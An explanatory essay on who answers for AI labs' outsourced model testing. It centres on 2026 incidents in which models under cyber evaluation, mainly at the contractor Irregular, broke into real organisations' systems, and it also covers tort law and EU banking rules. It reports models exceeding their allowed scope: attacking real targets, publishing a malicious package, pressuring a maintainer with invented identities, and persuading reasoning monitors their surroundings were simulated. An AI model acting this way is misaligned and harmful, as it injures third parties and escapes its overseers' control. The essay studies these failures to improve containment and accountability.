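# Accountability for AI labs that contract out evaluation, security testing and data work

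## What labs contract out, and what accountability means here

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others. They build the models themselves but give some of the surrounding work to contractors, meaning outside firms and nonprofits that work for a lab under an agreement, paid or unpaid. Contractors test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, attack the safeguards around them, and produce training data. This work drew little interest outside the industry until the summer of 2026, when it came out that models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests at one small contractor, Irregular. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have since disclosed such incidents, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. It is not obvious who should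 answer for such work when it goes wrong.

The most visible contracted work is model evaluation, which measures what a model can do and, increasingly, what it tends to do. In April 2026, for example, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio spent eight days running its biology tests on two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects this and other cases from labs' and testers' own documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside assessors concentrate on tests like these and give comparatively little attention to how a lab governs its own risks.

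In security testing, the contractor plays the attacker. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh firm, tests leading models before release by trying to get past their safeguards with methods a malicious user might use. The line between security testing and evaluation is blurry. Irregular measures how well models can hack, and its list of research also includes a white paper written with Anthropic on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model.

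Labs also contract out data work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists crawling the web, licensing data from vendors and paying people to make it among the ways labs get training data. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2022 that the company hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI. The contractors wrote sample answers and ranked model outputs, and OpenAI trained InstructGPT on both.

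The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, says labs contract out testing to gain expertise, above all in specialised or classified fields where they lack the knowledge or the data, and to add capacity in busy testing periods. A contractor with scenarios and staff ready can also work to a release schedule. Another reason is credibility. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessment as a protection against self-confirmation and a way to build trust. The aims of capacity and credibility can conflict, because a lab that wants extra staff will want to direct their work, and a tester's findings are less credible when the lab closely directs the testing.

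Labs keep some work in-house because few others could do it. Before releasing gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain them into something dangerous. It ran the experiment itself because few organisations outside the big labs have the necessary infrastructure. It then asked outsiders to review the methods, and recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

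### From checkpoint to release decision

A pre-release engagement starts with a contract and a nondisclosure agreement. The lab then gives the tester access to a checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in development. For tests of dangerous abilities, it often supplies a reduced-safeguard model, which lacks the public version's filters and monitors. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, so a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what someone could do with the model after stealing it or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI has given cybersecurity and biology testers versions both with and without mitigations. It has let some other testers read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before its answer, because signs of deliberate underperformance may appear only there.

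Next the contractor builds the evaluation environment, the computers and simulated networks in which the model will act. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published after the break-ins, describes one. The engineers wanted to know whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get sensitive data from a production database. The model had to scout the company's assets, find and use private keys, gather information about the target, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Its instructions contained the fictional company's name and the internal network addresses where it should find the target.

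Irregular then runs simulations, typically at least thousands before a release. It tests the model the lab plans to ship and a baseline model for comparison, often along with others, and varies the parameters to cover different threats. The usual turnaround is about 48 to 72 hours. Some runs last hundreds of turns, so the logs are far longer than people can read in three days, and Irregular acknowledges that manual review is still necessary but not sufficient.

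Other testers take longer, or used to. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, allows a few days for the lightest, automated tier of tests, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. The most thorough tier can take several weeks. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models can carry out long tasks on their own, had three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025 and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to miclchen. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers said that their time with models had shrunk from weeks to days, and that they often had to share a single rate-limited connection with other groups. Irregular's two to three days are not strictly comparable, since a firm can reuse scenarios it built earlier, but they still leave little time for the checks that the Institute includes.

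When its work is done, the contractor reports to the lab, and the lab alone decides whether to release the model. METR got its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July and gave preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. OpenAI says that outside results help inform its deployment decisions, and it regularly publishes summaries of them in system cards, the documents that accompany a release.

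*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that taking part in an evaluation gives no authority over its design, execution or resources. Its main example is a 2025 joint exercise by government institutes. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated test data in Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. A contractor like Irregular has much more control than Kenya did, because it designs the scenarios and owns the environment, but the lab still controls the model, the deadline and the decision.

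### First, second and third parties

Evaluations fall into three types, depending on the evaluator's relationship to the lab. The lab conducts first-party evaluations itself and hires contractors to conduct second-party evaluations. Third-party evaluations are done by people with no commercial or contractual tie to the lab. Bommasani and colleagues value them for this independence and for the number and variety of people who could take part.

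Journalists and labs use "third party" far more loosely. Semafor put Irregular under a headline about third-party testers. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the Irregular incident, which did much the same and also called the firm "one of our external cybersecurity testing partners". The Frontier Model Forum applies the term even to outsiders who only add capacity to a lab's internal testing. Yet in the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, the assessor is a "Supplier" who performs "Services" and needs written approval before publishing, which makes it a second party by any ordinary reading.

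Under the strict definition, almost every pre-release evaluator is a second party unless the law lets it demand access. Testing an unreleased model requires access to it, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that an agreement between evaluator and developer will usually govern that access. A pure third party is someone like an academic who tests a public model from her own account. It seems better to treat the distinction between second and third parties as a scale, and to ask who pays each organisation and what it needs from the lab.

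Irregular is clearly a second party, since it calls the labs its customers. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that it has about 35 staff and has raised $80 million from investors led by the venture funds Sequoia and Redpoint.

Apollo Research is harder to classify because it is unclear whether it accepts payment from OpenAI. It is known for studying whether models scheme against their developers, and CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) groups it with small evaluators that mostly operate as nonprofits. Apollo published its report on OpenAI's o1 model after OpenAI had reviewed the text, so the contractual tie is clear. But OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that some decline, without naming them.

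METR runs mainly on donations and refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies, though it makes significant free use of their models. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, says AI companies have not paid it to run evaluations either. Anthropic went further in October 2026, giving six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access close to an employee's, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. That makes them embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with continuing access to its staff and systems. Anthropic waived its right to block their publications, apart from narrow categories such as customer data. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level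 access to assess AI risks*, one security executive welcomed METR as an "independent third party". That description is fair with regard to money, but METR works at Anthropic by agreement. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that when labs grant testers access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

The UK AI Security Institute is a publicly funded state body and the most commercially independent of the labs among the four. Its pre-release tests still depend on the companies' cooperation. It also has ties to the contractors. Girard reports in *Agents* that two specialist firms, one of them Irregular, helped build its advanced test tasks.

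### Accountability, and what it is not

People use "accountability" to mean many things, from good character to legal liability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament, a board or a client, but it must be a specific person or body entitled to an explanation.

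Responsibility, by contrast, means having a task or duty, and a lab can have it even if no one ever questions the lab about it. Liability is legal exposure. A court may order a lab to pay for damage, which is one of the consequences an actor can face, but a lab that settles a claim without explaining its conduct has dealt with its liability without being held accountable. Transparency is disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues call it a necessary but often insufficient foundation for accountability, and they accept that it does not guarantee redress when a technology does harm.

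Suppose a contractor's test goes wrong and the lab publishes a full and honest report, with the timeline, the logs and its own mistakes. If nobody who reads the report can fine the lab, stop a release or compel an answer to a follow-up question, the lab is not accountable in the full sense. It has explained itself, but it volunteered the explanation and chose its scope, and it answers to no forum. Readers do have some power, since journalists can embarrass a company and customers can leave it, and Bovens counted bad publicity as a possible consequence. That seems to make the lab weakly accountable to public opinion, for as long as the public stays interested. The lab would be fully accountable if the same report went to a regulator with powers to investigate and punish.

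Irregular was accountable to its clients in a way that it was not to the press or, unless they sued, to the organisations whose systems the models had entered. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson, asked about further incidents, replied that the investigation was ongoing and that they could not "go into further details". Irregular later published its findings, but The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the post gave no total number of incidents. It did give a rate, fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but nobody can turn that into a count without the number of simulations. Reporters could only report the omission. The labs could take their business elsewhere, though Globes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to go on working with the firm, which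 may or may not have been wise.

### Who answers, and who has a say

At present, labs decide almost entirely for themselves whether to contract work out and to whom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's published safety framework at 25% on the replication of tests by outsiders. OpenAI had promised to work with outside evaluators only if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) find in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that labs across the industry largely control what gets tested, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns.

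A lab can answer for outsourced work without giving others a say in whether to outsource it, or do the reverse. It might accept full liability for a contractor's mistake, explain itself to a regulator and pay a fine, yet have consulted nobody before it sent a reduced-safeguard model to a firm of 35 people. Or it might consult its safety staff and a regulator about that choice and weigh their advice carefully, yet leave the victims of a botched test with nobody to turn to. Bovens's forum mostly judges conduct after the fact, but anyone who wants a say in whether to outsource needs it while the lab can still change its plan.

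## One contractor and four labs: the 2026 testing failures

In the first half of 2026, Irregular ran tests in an evaluation environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into machines on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told that the environment had no internet access. In a small number of runs, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations.

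On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an in-house test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic found a different problem in its own tests only because this disclosure led it to check. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began searching old transcripts on 23 July for signs that its model, Claude, had got online during tests. It found some that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. Of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, six had ended in break-ins. Anthropic grouped them into three incidents at three organisations, the earliest in April. By 30 July, when it published, it had managed to reach two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

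In the most harmful incident, Irregular had invented a company as the target, but a real organisation happened to have a website under the same name. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real organisation, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company unconnected with the exercise and stopped after identifying the company as real.

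Anthropic's count was too low. It later acknowledged that the AI agent it used to search the transcripts had missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* dates the announcement to 9 September. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of all kinds and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. Anthropic found nothing else as serious. The total is now four incidents in seven runs, starting in January rather than April.

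The January incident also exposed a flaw in the test's design, which gave the model no way to quit. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target, making the exercise impossible. It tried to quit eight times, then attacked a stranger's machine. A working way to quit might have prevented the attack.

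### Who told whom

Anthropic saw the first suspicious transcripts on 23 July and stopped its own tests at once. It told Irregular about the break-ins on 27 July, the same day it notified the victims, so the contractor learned from a customer that its own environment was open to the internet. Irregular had other customers, and it is unclear from either company's account whether those customers' tests continued during the four days.

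In a 4 August post, OpenAI said that Irregular had notified it on 29 July and mentioned related incidents at other labs. Meta confirmed its own case the following week, and ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular told the BBC it was exactly the issue Anthropic had disclosed. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google, the last of the four, confirmed to Bloomberg that its Gemini model had broken into three company systems in May. Irregular then confirmed that all four labs' cases were part of one issue and that it had told the developers in late July.

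| Lab | How it found out | When the public heard | What it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July; fourth incident on 9 September | Four incidents in seven runs |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August | A break-in at one website |
| Meta | Irregular told it in late July | About 5 August | A break-in at one company |
| Google | Irregular told it in late July | About 18 September | Break-ins to three company systems |

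Irregular said it had held back its report until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. But the report came out on 14 August, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), five weeks before Google's confirmation. Elsewhere in the report, Irregular mentions waiting only for "some of the relevant parties", which fits the dates better. A contractor has good reason not to name a customer before the customer has spoken, but Irregular could still have written that not every affected lab had come forward. Readers in August would then have known that the list was incomplete.

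### Where the accounts differ

Irregular attributes all the incidents to a single evaluation scenario and says the labs' disclosures are "not materially separate incidents". But Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular's report examines only the coincidence of names, which can't explain why a model published a software package or attacked an unrelated company. Most likely, one fault in the network settings affected several scenarios, and the name made matters worse in one of them. Irregular would then be right that the incidents shared one underlying issue, but they would have involved more than one scenario. This matters for the repair because a better procedure for choosing fictional names would have prevented only some of the break-ins.

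Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, raised a similar objection, telling The Record that incidents with a shared root cause are still separate. He also noticed that Irregular explained the coincidence of names in three ways. It blamed human oversight, then the obscurity of the real website, and in its lessons it warned that someone may register a matching name after a test has been designed. One of Irregular's proposed remedies, continuously rechecking names, would help mainly in the last case, and the report does not make clear whether that happened.

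Nobody can work out the number of victims by adding up the labs' figures, either. Irregular says that different models targeted the same real website, so two or more labs may be describing attacks on the same organisation. Only Irregular can produce the total, which its report left out.

It is not entirely clear what kind of mistake left the connection open. In its July post, Anthropic attributes it first to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and later to a misconfiguration that neither side knew about. A misunderstanding would mean that the two companies had never properly agreed how the test should run, so both would be to blame, whereas a misconfiguration would mean that Irregular built something other than what it intended. OpenAI mentions only a misconfiguration. Irregular calls the access unintentional, but the first item on its list of lessons is clearer communication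 with customers about each test's setup.

The companies also disagree about how much the models' behaviour contributed. Irregular wrote that the website was so poorly secured that most frontier models could have broken into it, and that the incident showed nothing notable about any particular model. But its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* that the models had compounded the firm's error by acting in powerful and unexpected ways.

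In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developers intend. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it blamed both. In September it conceded that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes its models as reckless and biased in how they read the evidence, but it still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. The open connection therefore remains the main fault, and the models' behaviour explains why it did so much damage.

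### What outsiders could check

Woodward's broadest complaint about Irregular's report was that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The report gives no dates for corrective measures, names nobody responsible for them, and sets no criteria for judging whether they worked. The complaint seems fair. A lab deciding whether to send Irregular another reduced-safeguard model can ask for the details privately, but a regulator or victim relying on the public report can't tell a thorough repair from a cosmetic one. The Record was less fair in suggesting that Irregular had not said whether victims had been notified. Irregular did say that they had been, but not who notified them or when.

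Anthropic gave outsiders more information. It published the transcript of the software package incident, which outsiders had already traced. Hakan (2026), in *The recent Anthropic security incident*, a journalist's newsletter, reports that a member of an online group had apparently identified the package within weeks of the first disclosure. Hakan confirmed that he was right. Woodward and Rogoyski, in *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions*, called Anthropic's statement "more candid than most", although they disliked its description of a model as "willing" to do harm. But Anthropic withheld the other transcripts in July to protect the victims, so outsiders could check this incident far better than the rest.

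### How the fault went unnoticed

The mistake lasted because both companies relied on an assumption that neither had tested. Anthropic lists the missing checks, most of which are ordinary. Somebody could have tried every route to the internet before the tests, watched the logs during them, or read the transcripts and network records more carefully afterwards. Anthropic says both companies could have done more. Each also knew something that should have worried the other. Irregular had built the network and could inspect it, while Anthropic had chosen to supply models without their usual filters and knew how much depended on containment.

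Irregular argues that monitoring such tests is unusually hard. Security software looks for attacks, but the logs of a hacking test are mostly attacks the model is supposed to make. The break-ins were also rare and usually came hundreds of turns into a run. At Irregular's rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000, a reviewer picking transcripts at random would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one break-in.

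But Irregular could have found the fault without detecting a break-in. The environment was meant to be offline, so one attempt to load an outside web page would have revealed the open connection before the first model ran. Irregular's argument explains why it missed the break-ins, but it explains much less well why it missed the open connection. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this was a problem to solve before selling the service.

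Irregular also defends internet access in principle, arguing that real attackers use the internet, so a test that forbids it may underestimate what a model could do for them after release. This is a reasonable argument for some tests, and Anthropic has also called for a discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. But it does not justify the access in these tests, which Irregular says was unintentional.

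Anthropic had supplied models with reduced safeguards, as is normal for this kind of test, so isolation was the only reliable barrier between them and the outside world. The open connection removed that barrier. Anthropic has since found that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch such behaviour. Separate monitors, which review a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning made a persuasive case that its surroundings were simulated.

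For the same reason, nobody should count the models' own restraint as a barrier. The internal research model did stop when it recognised a real target, which looked encouraging in July, but when researchers re-ran parts of its transcript, it usually carried on. In a simulated test with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published on 12 November, warns organisations against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards and advises them to test their emergency shutdown procedures in advance. Telling a model in the prompt that it has no internet access does not contain it, and in this case it made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the test.

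Because the four labs shared a contractor, one firm's mistake became an incident at all of them. Constantin points out that this makes it a story about managing suppliers rather than about what models can do, since the cause was one badly configured environment and not four labs losing control of four models. Each lab could regard Irregular's tests as an outside check on its own work, but the checks all had the same weak point. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* adds that a customer may define the scope of a test perfectly and still depend on infrastructure it cannot inspect. It suggests that buyers ask whether the tester could tell them, months later, which of their runs had gone through a faulty configuration.

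Depending on one contractor has some advantages too. Irregular warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and it could protect every customer who used an evaluation by disabling that evaluation. If the labs had used four separate contractors, three of them might not have learned that they had a similar problem. But the warning was quick only once somebody had noticed the problem, and Irregular had been better placed to notice it than any single lab, because it could see the results of all its customers' tests while each lab presumably saw only its own.

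### Similar failures without a contractor

Organisations that ran their own tests also had trouble, so contracting out was not the whole cause. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own in the same week that Anthropic was reviewing its transcripts.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, a model took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 19 actions in all. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the worst case, a model invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

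AISI had deliberately switched on internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would, and it had also switched off the developers' filters. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the models had no explicit instructions about what they were not allowed to do online. AISI says it had judged this setup acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Irregular, by contrast, seems not to have weighed the risk of an open connection in these tests, because nobody there thought the models had internet access.

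AISI did much better at detection. Its security team spotted unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and had stopped everything within about an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring, and AISI admits it had no system for watching the test as it ran. Still, ordinary monitoring caught a model on a network where internet traffic was allowed. That makes Irregular harder to excuse, because it only had to look for traffic on a network that should have had none.

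The comparison is imperfect because AISI ran the test itself, but to the labs it was still another outside body holding their reduced-safeguard models. AISI has also used Irregular to help build some of its advanced tasks, although its incident report does not mention the firm. The dates raise a further question about how labs deal with several testers at once. Anthropic had identified Mythos 5's earlier break-in by 24 July, and AISI's tests began the next day. Anthropic's July account mentions notifying Irregular and the victims, but does not mention warning other testers who had the same model. When AISI's tests began, Anthropic had known about the break-in for only a day and thought the trouble lay mainly in Irregular's setup.

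OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is a stronger test because the lab ran that evaluation in-house. It shows that a lab can lose control of a test even with its own staff, its own infrastructure and an isolated environment. The models got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, which Martin called a genuine escape, unlike the incidents at Irregular. According to SC Media's commentary, Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 actions by the agents, which had touched four accounts on four outside services.

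A lab may also fail to disclose an incident promptly when no contractor is involved. In September, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and several other sites. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident before Reuters reported it, and the report mentions no contractor.

METR, another outside tester, has checked whether it had the same trouble as Irregular. It said on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR 2026). This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's first scan missed an incident. METR promised a fuller update.

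This kind of failure can happen without outsourcing, and these cases are too few to show whether outsourcing made it more likely. Outsourcing did split the job of checking between two companies, each of which had some reason to think the other had done it. It also spread one mistake across four labs and meant that the public learned about it piecemeal. A lab that tests in-house would avoid these problems, but it would still need isolation, live monitoring and someone responsible for confirming that both work.

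### After the disclosures

AISI has been the most specific about its fixes. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during the tests, and a review of how it designs them. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and was resuming most of the work. Anthropic and OpenAI have been revising what they require of outside testers.

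Independent findings are taking longer. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of the company's incidents, with access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, which the two sides could extend. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it is about how the company uses AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the break-ins, whose findings METR does not yet appear to have published. Irregular's promised white paper on safe testing does not seem to have appeared either.

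The victims' position is even less clear. In August none of the companies would tell Martin whether an affected organisation was considering legal action, or whether the police had been in touch. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who runs the security firm ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that a criminal complaint from a victim would oblige prosecutors to investigate, though that surely depends on the country. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is generous to the contractor, but it doesn't settle what either company owes the organisations whose systems were breached during their test.

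## Responsibility that stays with the client

When Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, it volunteered for what the law requires of clients in several industries. Under this rule, called retained responsibility, a firm still answers for a task after contracting it out. The firm and the contractor can agree which of them will bear the cost of a mistake, but the firm can't tell the people it owes a duty to that they should complain to the contractor instead. Lord Blackburn, a British judge, said in 1881 that someone with a duty may ask the contractor for an indemnity (a promise to reimburse him) but "cannot thereby relieve himself from liability to those injured". The UK Supreme Court quoted this passage in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013).

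Who can hold the client accountable depends on the field. In tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, it is the person who suffered the harm. In a regulated industry it is usually the regulator, which can step in before anyone gets hurt. The contractor is often accountable as well, and under American drug regulation it can take over some of the client's duties altogether.

### The ordinary rule in tort

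Outside regulated industries, a client is normally not liable for the negligence of an independent contractor, meaning one that runs its own business and decides how to do the work. In the United States, the usual statement of this rule is section 409 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law that does not bind judges but often guides them. English law starts from the same rule. An employer is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence, even if it did nothing wrong itself, but Woodland confirms that this liability has never extended to truly independent contractors.

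If an OpenAI engineer carelessly leaves a test connected to the internet, OpenAI is liable for any resulting harm. If an engineer at Irregular makes the same mistake with the same model, only Irregular is liable by default. The victim still has a claim, but compensation depends on whether Irregular, a firm of about 35 people, or its insurer can pay.

The main argument for the rule is that contractors know their work better than their clients do. In *Van Fossen v. MidAmerican Energy Company*, available on FindLaw, the Iowa Supreme Court considered the case of a man who worked for contractors at a power plant and carried asbestos dust home on his clothes. His wife washed the clothes for years and died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. He sued the plant's owners and lost. The court reasoned that the contractors were best placed to understand the risks and take precautions, and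 that it would be inefficient to make clients learn every trade they hire. This argument only partly fits an AI lab, because a contractor like Irregular knows its own network best, but the lab knows more than anyone about what its model might do.

The rule also has many exceptions. The law firm Haynes Boone cites a Minnesota court that in 1937 called the rule important mainly "as a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions".

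### What a stranger could claim from a lab

If a model being tested by a contractor breaks into an unrelated company's systems, the company might sue the lab, arguing that it chose the contractor carelessly. Section 411 of the Restatement makes a client liable for failing to take reasonable care to hire a competent contractor, and a similar claim may be possible in England after Woodland. Esposito's *A Court's Silence Broken* describes an Illinois decision that section 411 does not protect workers on a jobsite, partly because they can protect themselves better than the public can and receive compensation through their employer. Neither reason applies to a company that did not know a test was taking place.

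But a lab that hired Irregular in early 2026 would have a decent defence. The firm was specialised and well funded, and AISI had used it too. The company would also have to show that a proper check would have revealed the problem. Evaluators have no established licence to serve as a benchmark, and there is no settled view of what checks a reasonable lab makes before handing over a reduced-safeguard model. A lab that hired Irregular again after July without examining the repairs would be in a weaker position.

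The company could argue instead that testing a model's hacking ability is dangerous work. Section 413, which Justia's *Sievers v. McClure* reproduces, applies when a client should recognise that the work is likely to create "a peculiar unreasonable risk of physical harm" without special precautions. The client must then provide for those precautions, in the contract or otherwise. A lab that never settled who would confirm the isolation might be at fault under this section. Section 416 can make the client liable for the contractor's carelessness even if the contract required the precautions. The California Supreme Court's *Toland v. Sunland Housing Group, Inc.* (1998) discusses both sections in light of an earlier ruling that protected clients from claims by a contractor's own employees. The reason for that protection was that workers' compensation, which does not cover outsiders, already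 covers those employees' injuries.

The lab would reply that the danger came from bad work and not from the work itself. The Iowa Supreme Court accepted this argument in Van Fossen, holding that a contractor's failure to take routine precautions does not create a peculiar risk. Section 427, on inherently dangerous work, did not help the widower either, because it requires a danger that remains even when the contractor does the job properly. Iowa's courts have rejected claims about asbestos dust and about fumes from a live gas line on such grounds. But in two early roofing cases, the supreme court applied the peculiar-risk exception with hardly any explanation, so it is difficult to predict whether the exception will cover a new kind of work.

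A properly isolated test should harm nobody, which helps the lab. But isolation looks more like a special precaution than a routine one when the job is to run a capable hacking model with its filters off. OpenAI's models also escaped from an isolated environment in the Hugging Face incident. If that keeps happening, even well-run tests will be dangerous, and section 427 will fit better. For now, section 416 seems to be the company's best argument in an American court, though I think either side could lose on it.

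An English court would probably be less receptive. Lord Sumption wrote in Woodland that many decisions on hazardous work rest on arbitrary distinctions that "may be ripe for re-examination". He also thought those cases typically involve an injury in a place the client controls, and a lab does not control a third party's servers.

The exception that the UK Supreme Court did develop in Woodland concerns non-delegable duties. Someone with such a duty must do more than take care personally, and has to ensure that whoever does the work takes care. The claimant was a ten-year-old girl who suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The education authority had hired a contractor to provide the lessons, and the court held that the authority could still owe the girl a duty of its own. It set out five features of such cases:

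1. The claimant is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
2. An existing relationship puts the claimant in the defendant's care and implies a positive duty to protect them.
3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
4. The defendant has delegated part of the duty to a contractor, along with the control over the claimant that goes with it.
5. The contractor was negligent in doing the very thing the defendant had delegated.

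A stranger fails at the second step because it had no relationship with the lab before the break-in. It also could not rely on how dangerous the model was, since Lord Sumption held that the degree of risk cannot by itself make a duty non-delegable. A lab's own customers might have a claim in contract. Someone who contracts to do work carefully normally promises that whoever does the work will take care, so a lab could be in breach if it let a tester mishandle a customer's data. According to the judgment, a statute can also place a positive duty on a firm personally, and the firm then stays responsible after delegating the work. A legislature could therefore close the gap for strangers by requiring labs themselves to keep their tests contained.

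### What remains unsettled

The sections of the Restatement at issue refer to physical harm. A deleted database might count as damaged property, but copied credentials are harder to describe that way, and a court could treat the cost of an investigation as purely economic loss. It is also unclear which country's law would apply when an American lab's model breaks into a company in a third country during a test run by an Israeli firm.

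The company might also avoid the contractor rule. Testers often use a model through a connection to the lab, so the lab may be running the model on its own computers throughout the test. The company could then argue that it is suing the lab for the lab's own conduct. This argument looks strong to me on the facts, but the lab would answer that it only supplied a tool and that Irregular chose the target.

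Tort law also gives a lab a reason not to supervise its contractors closely. Under section 414, as the Iowa court applies it in the decision on FindLaw, a client can become liable if it keeps control over the contractor's day-to-day operations. A lab that inspects the network every morning may therefore take on more legal risk than one that never inspects it. The rules in regulated industries mostly avoid this problem by making the client responsible from the start and requiring it to supervise.

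### Banking: a register of contracts and oversight of suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage risks from computing and data services. DORA has applied since 17 January 2025, according to BaFin, the German financial regulator. Under article 28, as published on EUR-Lex, a firm that buys such services remains "fully responsible" at all times for its obligations under DORA and financial services law, so a bank can't excuse a breach by blaming its supplier.

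DORA stands out because it also lets regulators see the contracts. Each firm must keep a register of them, mark those that support critical or important functions, and hand it over on request. It must also report new arrangements at least once a year and tell the regulator "in a timely manner" about any planned contract for a critical or important function. BaFin explains that supervisors need this overview to detect connections between firms and identify the suppliers on which much of the sector depends. A single bank can't see these connections in its own contracts. Similarly, a lab that uses Irregular may not know how many of its competitors do too.

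Before signing, the firm must check that the supplier is suitable and look for conflicts of interest. For critical functions, article 29 also requires the firm to consider any subcontractors and how easily it could replace the supplier. The firm also needs a documented and tested exit plan, so that it can move the work to another supplier or back in-house without disrupting its business.

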